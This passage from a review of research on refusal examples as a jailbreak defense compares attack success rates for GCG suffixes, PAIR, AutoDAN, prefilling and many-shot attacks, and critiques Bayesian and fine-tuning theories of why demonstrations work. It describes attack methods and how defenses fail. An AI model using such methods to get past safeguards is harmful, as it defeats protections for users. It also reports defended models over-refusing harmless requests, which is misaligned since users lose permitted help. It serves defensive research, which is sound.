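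One of these methods, GCG, computes a string of characters, or suffix, that makes a model less likely to refuse the request it follows. A suffix computed for one model often works on another, so the researchers first tried suffixes they had prepared on other models. The second method, PAIR, has another language model rewrite the request over 20 rounds. For comparison, they also tested the self-reminder, an earlier defense that adds an instruction to the system message reminding the model to give only safe answers. These are the attack success rates on AdvBench:

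| Attack and model | No defense | Self-reminder | One refusal example | Two refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix, Vicuna-7B | 60% | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| Transferred suffix, Llama-2-7B | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Transferred suffix, Qwen-7B | 35% | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| Transferred suffix, GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 59% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR, Llama-2-7B | 26% | 25% | 16% | 2% |
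| PAIR, Qwen-7B | 43% | 34% | 14% | 12% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 20% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

Refusal examples that protect one model against one attack may not work as well for other combinations of model and attack. They protected Vicuna better against suffixes than against PAIR, perhaps because a suffix leaves the request in plain words, so it still looks like the requests in the examples, whereas PAIR may rewrite it until the resemblance is gone. But Qwen was much better protected against PAIR than against suffixes, and Llama-2 and GPT-4 resisted both attacks well.

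Two examples did at least as well as the self-reminder in every row, and usually much better. The comparison somewhat favors the examples over a general reminder, because they came from the same set of requests as the test and may have matched the test requests in subject and wording.

Transferred suffixes also show only what happens when the attacker hasn't prepared for the defense. For a harder test, Wei and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, which they tuned with the refusal examples already in the prompt. They used GCG and AutoDAN, which searches for text to put before the request. Both need access to a model's internal calculations, so this test left out GPT-4. The averages for the three open models were:

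| Adaptive attack | No defense | Self-reminder | One refusal example | Two refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 65% | 55% | 48% | 40% |
| AutoDAN | 67% | 64% | 56% | 44% |

The examples still help, but far less than they first seemed to. With two examples on Vicuna, transferred suffixes succeeded only 4% of the time, but suffixes tuned against the defended model succeeded 75% of the time, down from 95% with no defense. Each attack had 100 steps to search for a good prompt, so a longer search might succeed more often.

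In a third kind of attack, prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, which anyone who runs an open model can do. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, tested refusal examples against this attack on nine open models. The attack's average success rate on AdvBench, as scored by a model judge, fell from 62% to 50%. Most of that drop came from two Falcon models. For the other seven, the average fell from 54% to 52%, and for Vicuna-7B the rate rose from 92.5% to 93.7%. In a further test on three models, increasing the number of refusal examples from 2 to 16 made little or no difference.

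A plain refusal example mainly shows a model how to begin a refusal, so it helps little once the reply has begun in some other way. Xue and colleagues therefore tried protective examples in which the assistant switches to refusing partway through its reply. These lowered the average success rate to 11% but also caused serious over-refusal.

### Little room for improvement on plain requests

A test without an attack would have missed nearly all of this protection. With no defense, the four models that Wei and colleagues tested answered at most 1% of plain harmful requests from AdvBench, so refusal examples could lower that rate by at most one percentage point.

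Some chat models do have room to improve. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent plain AdvBench requests to eight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Five gave a safe response at least 97% of the time, but DeepSeek-7B-Chat did so only 54.8% of the time. When the researchers combined the same requests with six known attacks, the share of safe responses ranged from 86.5% for Llama-2-7B to 21.7% for DeepSeek.

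The label studies suggested that refusal examples would help most where a model still answers some plain harmful requests, but the evidence for that is mixed. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defenses on six open models from 2024. With no defense, these models answered between 7.5% and 31.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest, a set that combines harmful requests with safe ones that look dangerous. Adding refusal examples lowered the rate for three models and raised it for the other three. The average fell only from 18.5% to 18.1%.

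There were only about 200 harmful requests, so many of the changes could be noise. The largest increase was from 28% to 35%, for a version of Mistral-7B. The requests in XSTest may also be less clear-cut than those in AdvBench, which would make a refusal example a poorer guide to them. Even so, these results are evidence against the idea that refusal examples reliably strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse.

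### Role prompts and task prompts

A developer's prompt usually contains both written instructions and examples, and the two may interact. Wang and colleagues tested this with two short system messages. The role prompt described the model as a safe and helpful assistant, and the task prompt described its task as giving safe and helpful responses. Both included an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The researchers added to each message either three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals of harmful requests.

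They report that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The table shows the share of safe responses on AdvBench under the six attacks, so higher is better. The last row is the same model as the second row, but with its reasoning mode on, so it works through a problem in writing before answering.

| Model | Role prompt | Role and harmless examples | Role and refusals | Task prompt | Task and harmless examples | Task and refusals |
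|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

The averages they quote exaggerate the contrast because they don't cover the same models. Wang and colleagues give the role prompt a gain of 2.0 points from harmless examples and 2.2 from refusals, and at one point they say that these figures exclude the reasoning model. Their averages for the task prompt include it. Recalculating everything from the table on the same basis gives:

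| Examples added | Role, as reported | Role, all five | Role, without reasoning model | Task, as reported | Task, all five | Task, without reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.4 | −6.6 | −6.6 | −7.0 |
| Refusals | +2.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −8.7 | −8.7 | −6.9 |

The reported gain of 2.0 points doesn't match either calculation. It equals the average gain for the three models that improved, though this may be a coincidence.

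Refusal examples make the task prompt less effective by an average of about 7 points or more, with or without the reasoning model. They improve the role prompt on average only when the reasoning model is excluded. Even then the gain is small, partly because the role prompt alone had already brought the other four models to between 94.6% and 98.8%.

Results from all four of the study's data sets, which include HarmBench and XSTest, are weaker again. Wang and colleagues report these average changes, with standard deviations to show how much the results varied:

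| Prompt and examples | Average change in safe responses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Role and harmless examples | −0.6 points | 3.1 |
| Role and refusals | −0.9 points | 5.4 |
| Task and harmless examples | −3.0 points | 7.6 |
| Task and refusals | −4.0 points | 5.4 |

Every average is negative and smaller in magnitude than its standard deviation. Without the reasoning model, harmless examples improve the role prompt by 0.8 points. Three examples probably add very little to a good role prompt and may damage a task prompt, depending on the model.

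Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role by showing the assistant acting it out, but distract the model from a task instruction by taking up its attention. The distraction argument is incomplete, because the two system messages are about equally long and occupy the same place, so additional text should draw attention away from both. The researchers also tested only one wording of each prompt, and both wordings mention refusing, so the results may differ because of the phrasing rather than because of a general difference between roles and tasks.

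Most of the protection in this study came from the written prompts. On AdvBench, the five models gave safe responses 75.5% of the time on average with no defense, 94.9% with the role prompt and 91.1% with the task prompt. Even the weakened combination of task prompt and refusals was safer than no defense in all five models. But in the tests by Wei and colleagues, the written self-reminder gave much less protection than two examples. The two studies don't settle whether instructions or examples protect better, because the attacks differed and Wang and colleagues never tested examples without a system message of their own.

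Refusal examples lowered the reasoning model's score in every combination, by 13.2 points with the role prompt and 15.9 with the task prompt. With reasoning turned off, the same model's score still fell by 1.9 and 10.7 points, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of written reasoning gives an attack another chance to influence the model, but they tested only one reasoning model in these combinations.

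Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, got nearly the opposite result. They instructed models to reason about safety before answering and gave them either a long set of written rules or a short rule with illustrative cases. These cases are broader than refusal examples, since they are meant to show how to judge a request. The researchers then measured attack success on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests:

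| Model and attack | No addition | Written rules | Short rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, plain requests | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, plain requests | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, PAIR | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Deepthought-8B, plain requests | 6.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |

Deepthought-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, became much safer under attack, while the two Llama models became much less safe. Cases worked better than rules throughout, but under PAIR the Llama models did best with neither. The instruction to reason may have caused some of the harm, since the Llama models had not been trained to reason.

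All three models also answered slightly fewer plain harmful requests with cases than without them. A test on plain requests alone would therefore have made the cases look like an improvement for the Llama models, even though the cases made PAIR far more successful against those models.

### The cost in harmless requests

A refusal example can lead to over-refusal because it doesn't show how broadly the model should refuse. A model shown a refusal to help someone break into another person's account may also refuse to help a user who is locked out of their own. Varshney, Dolin and colleagues noted in *The Art of Defending* (2024) that research on defenses had largely overlooked this problem.

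Wei and colleagues claim that their defense doesn't have this problem, but they ran only general tests, which are poor at detecting it, and scores on those hardly changed. With two refusal examples, GPT-4's score on MT-Bench rose from 8.89 to 9.24 and Vicuna's fell from 6.68 to 6.59. On GLUE, a set of language tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 88.1 to 89.4 and Vicuna's fell from 70.3 to 69.8. Responses took at most 2% longer.

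*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows how much such tests can miss. It applied the self-reminder to diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On tests of science, mathematics and programming, the models refused less than 1% of the time on average. But on safe XSTest requests that look dangerous, the self-reminder raised refusals by 8.3 points, from 12.2%.

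Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct measurement for refusal examples. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The table shows five of their models, with their results on both halves of XSTest. (They couldn't test the self-reminder on Gemma, which doesn't accept system messages.)

| Model | Harmful answered, no defense | Harmful answered, refusal examples | Harmful answered, self-reminder | Safe refused, no defense | Safe refused, refusal examples | Safe refused, self-reminder |
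|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 6.8% | 11.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 12.5% | – | 6.4% | 7.2% | – |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 28.0% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5% | 26.0% | 33.5% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Four of these five models fully refused more safe requests with refusal examples than without them. Phi fully refused only 3.6% of safe requests, but its combined rate of full and partial refusals rose from 8.4% to 22.4%. DeepSeek showed the expected trade-off, with compliance on harmful requests falling by about five percentage points and refusal of safe ones rising by about five. Mistral complied with more harmful requests and refused more safe ones. On all four models tested with both methods, the self-reminder caused fewer full refusals of safe requests than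 the examples did, but on three of them it let through more harmful requests.

These drawbacks are small compared with those of some other defenses. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering it, cut harmful compliance to between 0% and 8.5% but made the models refuse between 17% and 81% of the safe XSTest requests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal examples offer a better balance than the most cautious methods. For some of these models, though, the drawbacks are small partly because the examples have little effect.

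Even a small increase in unnecessary refusals matters because the examples go into every conversation. On ordinary requests from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, refusal examples raised the rate of full refusals in Gemma, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi and Qwen by between 0.4 and 2.7 percentage points, or about 1.5 on average. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. If the examples lower the attacks' success rate by 25 points, as they did for adaptive GCG, they prevent 25 harmful answers. If they also raise refusals of the other requests by 1.5 points, they cause about 1,500 unnecessary refusals. The two figures come from different models, so this only gives an idea of scale. Using the examples could be worthwhile for a service where a single harmful answer would be a disaster, but it is much harder to justify for a recipe app.

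Refusal examples mostly preserved accuracy on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2 five tests of mathematics, law, health and instruction-following. Refusal examples changed the scores by no more than three points, except that Llama's accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 36%. The self-reminder lowered Llama's scores much more, by between 22 and 38 points on four of the five tests.

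The protective examples that worked best against interference with the start of a reply also had the clearest drawback. Xue and colleagues found that they made most of the tested models refuse many more harmless requests, and larger models were no better at avoiding this. A developer might try to mark the boundary between harmful and harmless requests by adding examples in which the assistant answers a question that sounds alarming but is harmless, but none of these studies tested such a mixture.

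### Evidence on newer models

A search found no study that measured the effect of refusal examples on a model released in 2026. Recent papers still test the method, but mostly as a baseline and on older models. *DoubtProbe* (2026), for example, compares a new defense with refusal examples and the self-reminder on Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024.

The nearest evidence on a recent commercial model comes from a test of a written instruction rather than refusal examples. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studied requests whose harmful purpose a model has to work out from a long text. A system message urging the model to apply safety judgment made all three tested models safer. Its effect on 100 harmless but sensitive requests, tested at three text lengths, varied by model. The message raised GPT-5.2's rate of complete refusals on these requests from 2.3% to 13.3%,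 and that of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 4.7% to 11.7%.

GPT-5.2 thus showed very little over-refusal until one added message caused a good deal of it. On the older models, refusal examples caused more full refusals of safe requests than a written reminder did. Examples might still cause less over-refusal than a reminder in a model like GPT-5.2, but the older results give no reason to expect it.

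## What explains the effect, and does the theory favor attack or defense?

The simplest mathematical theory of harmful and protective demonstrations, which Wei and colleagues proposed alongside their experiments, treats both kinds as equally strong. It predicts that attackers need more examples than defenders, but only because an aligned model is safe to begin with. Later work suggests that each additional example has less effect than the last, and that training may change a model's starting point without changing what it learns from examples. A 2026 paper claims that a single refusal can outweigh many harmful examples, but its argument has serious gaps.

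### Two sources of text

Imagine someone reading a transcript without knowing which of two assistants wrote the replies, one that answers harmful requests or one that refuses them. The reader starts out nearly certain that it was the one that refuses. Each reply changes how likely the reader thinks that is, and therefore what kind of reply the reader expects next.

Wei and colleagues treat a language model as this kind of reader. They write the probability that the model gives to any text s as a blend, or mixture, of two sources:

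P(s) = λ × P_H(s) + (1 − λ) × P_S(s)

P_H is the harmful source, P_S is the safe source, and λ is the weight on the harmful source before the model reads the prompt. Safety training pushes λ toward zero, but Wei and colleagues argue that it can't reach exactly zero because the text a model learns from includes harmful material. The two sources are a mathematical device and needn't correspond to separate parts of the network.

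Wolf, Avnery and colleagues had already split a model this way, into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They proved that, under their assumptions, some prompt can bring out the bad behavior if the ill-behaved component has any weight above zero, and that a long enough adversarial prompt can overcome protective text placed at the start. As evidence that the split is realistic, they report that LLaMA models represent text showing good and bad behavior in separate clusters.

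To calculate how many examples are enough, Wei and colleagues add three assumptions:

- Both sources are equally likely to produce any given request, so they differ only in their responses.
- Each source ignores earlier exchanges. The harmful source would answer a request in the same way after fifty refusals as after none.
- The sources are easy to tell apart. For any harmful request, the harmful source's favorite response is more than e^Δ times as probable under the harmful source as under the safe one. The reverse holds for the safe source's favorite response. Δ is a positive number, and it is the same in both directions.

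With these assumptions, only the number of examples matters. The requests cancel out because both sources give them the same probability. The responses can each count separately because neither source takes account of what came before. For a set D of k harmful demonstrations, with requests q₁ to q_k and responses a₁ to a_k,

P_S(D) / P_H(D) = Π P_S(aᵢ | qᵢ) / P_H(aᵢ | qᵢ) ≤ e^(−kΔ)

With Δ = 1, ten harmful examples are at least 22,000 times as probable under the harmful source as under the safe one, which is enough to overcome a very small λ.

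### How many examples are enough?

Wei and colleagues define a model's risk on a request as the expected harmfulness of its response, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack is strong enough when the model's risk is within a small margin ε of the harmful source's risk. They prove that the gap is never more than (2/λ) × P_S(D)/P_H(D), which is at most (2/λ) × e^(−kΔ). Requiring this to be no more than ε and solving for k gives the number of harmful examples that is sufficient. Swapping the two sources gives the number of protective examples:

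Attack: k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Defense: k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

Suppose that Δ = 1, λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.05. The terms are then:

| Term | Attack | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| ln 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Starting weight | ln 1,000 = 6.91 | ln(1/0.999) = 0.001 |
| ln(1/ε) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | 10.60 | 3.69 |
| Examples, rounded up | 11 | 4 |

The difference between 11 and 4 comes entirely from the starting weight. A protective example is no stronger than a harmful one, but fewer are needed because the model already puts 99.9% of its weight on the safe source. If λ were 0.5, attack and defense would each need five examples.

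Wei and colleagues note that this result fits their experiments, which used far fewer examples for defense than for attack. That is weak support, because they chose those numbers themselves and did not measure λ or Δ for any model.

The bounds also give numbers of examples that are sufficient but may be more than necessary. The defense bound of 4 is much too high. With λ = 0.001, the model's risk is already within 0.001 of the safe source's risk, so it needs no protective examples to come within 0.05. The bound is too high because the proof drops a factor equal to the starting weight on the source that the examples count against. Dropping this factor makes almost no difference for an attack, where it is 0.999, but it matters for a defense, where it is 0.001. If each example is worth exactly Δ, calculating the weights exactly gives a requirement of 10 harmful examples and no protective ones.

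The defense bound is therefore weak evidence of how useful refusal examples are in practice. It concerns a plain harmful request, while developers add refusals in case something else in the prompt has already shifted the model toward complying.

### The same calculation in log-odds

It is easier to see how the two kinds of example combine if we replace the weight w on the harmful source with its log-odds, ln(w / (1 − w)). Log-odds are zero when the two sources have equal weight and negative when the safe source has more. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then becomes simple addition. If each example is worth exactly Δ,

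log-odds = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + Δ × (harmful examples − protective examples)

With the same values as before, the results are:

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds | Weight on the harmful source |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 5 harmful | −1.9 | 13% |
| 7 harmful | 0.1 | 52% |
| 10 harmful | 3.1 | 96% |
| 10 harmful and 2 protective | 1.1 | 75% |
| 10 harmful and 7 protective | −3.9 | 2% |

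Each of the ten harmful examples moves the log-odds by the same amount, but the first five raise the weight by 13 percentage points and the next five raise it by 83. As with the power law, a steady change can look sudden.

The effect of protective examples also depends on the starting point. After ten harmful examples, two protective ones lower the weight by 21 percentage points. In a prompt with no harmful examples, the same two would lower it from 0.1% to about 0.01%, a difference too small for an ordinary test to detect. This is consistent with the finding that refusal examples can help a lot against some attacks even though plain requests left almost no room for improvement.

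The formula predicts that a harmful and a protective example cancel exactly, and that their order makes no difference, because a sum is the same in any order. Researchers have tested both predictions by putting both kinds of example in one prompt. By the formula, if a developer starts the prompt with two refusals, an attacker needs 12 harmful examples instead of 10 to reach the same point. This is a small case of the finite obstacle that Wolf and colleagues described. The developer has to set the number of refusals in advance, and the attacker can then add as many harmful examples as the prompt has room for.

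The prediction of equal force comes from Wei and colleagues' assumption that a single minimum, Δ, applies to both kinds of example. In practice, the two may carry different amounts of evidence, because a refusal is usually short and formulaic while a harmful answer is long and specific. If each refusal were worth 3 and each harmful example still worth 1, two refusals would reduce the weight on the harmful source from 96% to 5%. The three assumptions allow this, because they only require each example to be worth more than Δ.

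Another weakness is that the theory ignores the subject of an example. Under the theory, an answer to a request about fraud should make the model just as willing to help with violence. But in tests by Anil and colleagues, demonstrations from a single category of harm failed to elicit harmful answers in other categories. A more realistic theory would need several harmful sources, each producing harmful answers on different subjects.

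### Does every example count equally?

Wei and colleagues' own attack results suggest that later examples count for less. One can convert their success rates on AdvBench to log-odds, as a rough stand-in for the weight on the harmful source, and calculate how much each added example contributed:

| Model | Harmful examples | Success rate | Log-odds gained per added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0 to 1 | 1% to 8% | 2.2 |
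| Vicuna-7B | 1 to 5 | 8% to 45% | 0.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5 to 10 | 45% to 87% | 0.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 10 to 15 | 87% to 89% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | 5 to 10 | 1% to 46% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 10 to 15 | 46% to 79% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15 to 20 | 79% to 81% | 0.03 |

If every example contributed equally, the last column would be constant for each model. Part of the decline may have other causes. Some requests are harder to get answered than others, and averaging over them flattens the curve. Even a fully compliant model would fail at some requests. The 1% rates are also based on very few responses, so the gains calculated from them are uncertain.

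The persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly instead of counting successes. Their formula also adds the evidence from the examples to a prior in log-odds, but the evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is estimated from the data. Every example counts equally if α is zero, and each example adds less than the one before if α is between zero and one.

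They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. In their theory, this changes the prior (the model's starting point) but not the evidence from the examples, so the same rise in persona-like answers should happen earlier or later, and it did. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five data sets. Adding the prior and the evidence therefore predicts the model's answers very well on this task, though the answers are only one word long.

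Diminishing returns would make long attacks much less efficient. In the worked example, an attacker needed 10 examples that each added 1 unit of evidence. If the evidence instead grew with the square root of the number of examples (α = 0.5), the attacker would need almost 100.

They could also help the defender if the model discounts repeated examples of each kind separately. Under the same square-root rule, the hundredth harmful example would add only 0.05 to the log-odds, while the first refusal would subtract 1. One refusal would then cancel many late harmful examples, even though the first example of each kind had equal force. This is speculative, because Bigelow and colleagues did not mix examples of opposite kinds.

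### What training changes

The Bayesian scaling law proposed by Arora and colleagues extends the same reasoning to any number of tasks. The model starts with a prior probability ρ for each task. Each task m also gives some probability p to the kind of example in the prompt. After n such examples, the probability of another one is

P(next example) = Σ ρₘ pₘ^(n+1) / Σ ρₘ pₘ^n

Each new example multiplies a task's weight by p, so the tasks that predicted the examples well end up with most of the weight. In practice, Arora and colleagues multiply n by a coefficient K, because some examples are more informative than others. With only a harmful and a safe task, the log-odds of the harmful task are again a sum. They start at their prior value and gain K × ln(p_H/p_S) with each harmful example, where p_H and p_S are the probabilities that the harmful and safe tasks give to a harmful response. This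 increment plays the same role as Δ.

Training could make a model safer by lowering the prior of the harmful task (λ) or by weakening what each example teaches (Δ). Lowering λ adds a fixed number of examples to what the attacker needs, while lowering Δ multiplies the number. In the worked example, an attacker needed 10 harmful examples. Cutting λ a thousandfold, from one in a thousand to one in a million, would raise that to 17, while only halving Δ would raise it to 20.

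Arora and colleagues first tested the effect of training on small models with up to 114 million weights. They trained these models from scratch on sequences from five artificial random processes, each with its own statistical pattern, then fine-tuned them on sequences from only one. A small amount of fine-tuning sharply raised the prior of that process but left the models' knowledge of the other four largely intact, so examples could bring the suppressed patterns back. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped bringing these patterns back.

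They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. DPO changed more of the models' knowledge of each process, but it also damaged their knowledge of the favored process. The Bayesian formula fitted these models less well, with an average error of 8.5% compared with 2.8% before any fine-tuning, so its estimates of their priors and knowledge are less reliable.

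Arora and colleagues also tested a real model, comparing the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench requests and three tests of undesirable personality traits. According to the fitted formula, the Instruct version had lower priors for the unsafe behaviors. But with enough examples, the weight on those behaviors still rose until it leveled off, as it did in the base version. They conclude that ordinary instruction tuning changes the probability a model assigns to a task, but not what it has learned about the task.

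That conclusion fits the continued success of many-shot attacks on small open models, but it goes a little beyond the evidence. The evidence comes from one pair of models and from the small artificial models, in which heavier training eventually changed more than the prior. The conclusion also depends on using the right formula. Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on seven instruction-tuned models, and the average errors were all between 16.0% and 16.8%. They accept that other formulas fit equally well and do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. Their formula also differs from Bigelow and colleagues' on whether later examples count for less.

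Training might also make examples more effective. Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that RLHF makes a model's bad behavior easier to distinguish from its good behavior, which would mean a larger Δ in the mixture theory. If training lowered λ from 0.001 to 0.0001 but doubled Δ from 1 to 2, the model would look ten times safer with no examples in the prompt, but an attacker would need only 7 harmful examples instead of 10. Wolf and colleagues left this possibility for future research.

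### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

The Bayesian accounts describe a model's behavior but don't explain what happens inside it. Chen and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper on many-shot attacks that harmful demonstrations in the prompt change the model's internal activity in the same direction as fine-tuning on them would, although the weights stay the same and the change disappears when the conversation ends.

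Chen and colleagues first placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token. They then plotted this activity on two axes chosen to capture the main differences between ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one demonstration, the points lay mostly in the harmful region, where the model normally refuses. As the number of demonstrations increased, the points moved steadily toward the harmless region, and with 16 they were entirely inside it. Chen and colleagues call this movement representation drift.

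The drift is evidence that harmful demonstrations change how a model represents a request. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the model's activity, and this one doesn't compare harmful demonstrations with harmless text of the same length. That comparison matters because Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that a long prompt can weaken a model's safety behavior regardless of the prompt's content.

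Drift into the harmless region also doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. With 16 demonstrations, all of Qwen's points were on the harmless side, yet in the attack tests, only 22.0% of harmful requests succeeded on the same model with 32 demonstrations. The plotted request might be among the successes, but the success rates suggest that something besides position on this plot determines whether the model refuses.

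The theory begins with a piece of exact algebra, which Chen and colleagues adapt from work by Dherin and colleagues (2025). In each layer of a language model, a component called attention gathers information from the earlier text and passes the result on to a matrix of weights, W. Let A(x) be that result for the request x alone and A(C, x) the result when demonstrations C come before it. It is always possible (unless A(x) is zero) to find a change ΔW in the weights that has the same effect as the demonstrations:

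W × A(C, x) = (W + ΔW) × A(x)

For example, suppose W is 2, and the demonstrations change the result it multiplies from 3 to 4. The output is then 2 × 4 = 8. Without the demonstrations, a weight of 8/3 would give the same output, since 8/3 × 3 = 8. So demonstrations can change one layer's output exactly as a change in its weights would.

However, this doesn't make it fine-tuning. The equation holds for any text that comes before the request, even a recipe, and doesn't show whether ΔW makes harmful answers more probable. The required ΔW also depends on the request, so the equation may need different weights for each one, whereas fine-tuning produces a single new set for all requests.

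To connect the weight change to fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues use an approximation. Let Z(x) be the model's internal activity for the request, and let Lᵢ be the loss on demonstration i, which is the negative log-likelihood that fine-tuning would reduce. They derive

change in Z(x) ≈ −(η/N) × Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

where η is the size of the training step, N is the number of demonstrations, and ∇ means the rate of change as the weights vary. The formula is a standard first-order approximation, accurate when the step is small.

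Chen and colleagues call their derivation a proof, but it assumes its conclusion. They define the model's activity after reading the demonstrations as the activity it would have after a small step of fine-tuning on them, so the direction they calculate for that step has to match fine-tuning. A direct test would fine-tune a model on the same examples and compare the change in its activity with the drift. They report no such comparison, though they acknowledge that their approximation doesn't capture every detail of a real model.

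The formula also fails to explain why more demonstrations have a stronger effect, which was its main purpose. It divides by N, so it averages the demonstrations instead of adding them. If each one pushed the activity by 1 unit in the same direction, the total change would be 1 unit whether there were two demonstrations or sixteen. The effect would grow only if the step size η grew with N, and the derivation gives no reason for that. The paper's equation for ordinary fine-tuning, unlike this one, does add the examples.

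### Can one refusal outweigh many harmful examples?

Chen and colleagues use this account to argue that protective demonstrations affect a model much more strongly than harmful ones. Safety training teaches a model to give much the same refusal to many kinds of harmful requests, so they suggest that a single refusal example pushes the model strongly toward that one response, while harmful demonstrations push it weakly and in scattered directions.

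If that were true, the defender would have an advantage that the mixture theory does not include. The idea is plausible, since an example that matches heavily trained behavior might well have more effect than one that goes against it. But Chen and colleagues do not measure the size of either effect. Under their formula, a refusal could have a stronger, weaker or equal effect compared with a harmful example, depending on quantities they leave unknown. The closest support they cite is earlier research in which fine-tuning on a single safety example restored a model's refusals, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike adding examples to a prompt.

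Their explanation of the defense also has a problem. They place the refusal example after the harmful request and say it pulls the model's representation of the request back to the safe region. In the models they tested, the activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so text after the request can't change how the model has already represented the request. The refusal can still affect the reply, because the model reads it before starting to write, but it would have to do so in some other way.

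The defense lowers attack success rates considerably, but this doesn't establish that refusals inherently have a stronger effect than harmful examples. A refusal just before the reply may work because of its position, which the formula doesn't account for. Isolating that difference would require starting from the same log-odds, adding either one harmful or one protective example in the same place, and comparing how much each changes the log-odds.

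## Which examples win when harmful and protective ones share a prompt?

When a developer writes the start of a prompt and an attacker fills the rest, harmful examples usually win. They have the advantage of being more numerous and coming later. In one 2026 study, however, a single refusal placed after the user's request stopped nearly all many-shot attacks, though the study leaves some doubt about how it worked.

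### Two refusals against ten harmful examples

Wei and colleagues put both kinds of example in one prompt for Vicuna-7B. One or two refusals came first, as if from the developer, and 1, 5 or 10 harmful demonstrations followed, as if from the attacker. The attack success rates on AdvBench were:

| Refusals at the start | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
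| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

The mixture theory predicts that each refusal cancels one harmful example, so ten harmful examples and one refusal should have the same effect as nine harmful examples alone. The rise in the undefended success rate between five and ten examples suggests that the rate should then be about 81% with one refusal and 74% with two, but the actual rates were much lower.

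The theory also predicts that every refusal lowers the log-odds by the same amount. Converting the success rates to log-odds gives these reductions:

| Harmful examples in the prompt | First refusal | Second refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

With ten harmful examples in the prompt, adding one refusal had the same effect as removing between three and four of them, and adding a second had almost no further effect. With five, the first refusal offset only about half of one harmful example. The equal-weight prediction therefore fails, because a refusal can offset either more or less than one harmful example.

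If each additional example of the same kind had less effect, the model would respond strongly to the first refusal and weakly to the second. That fits the results with ten harmful examples. But the first refusal should then also have canceled several of the harmful examples when there were five, and it didn't.

These calculations are rough because a success rate is only a proxy for the quantity in the theory. The gap between 59% and 56% could be chance, and rates of 1% or 2% depend on very few responses. A better test would measure the negative log-likelihood of a fixed harmful response as each example is added. The refusals were always further from the reply than the harmful examples, so the results also can't separate the effect of an example's content from the effect of its position.

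### Twenty refusals against 205 harmful examples

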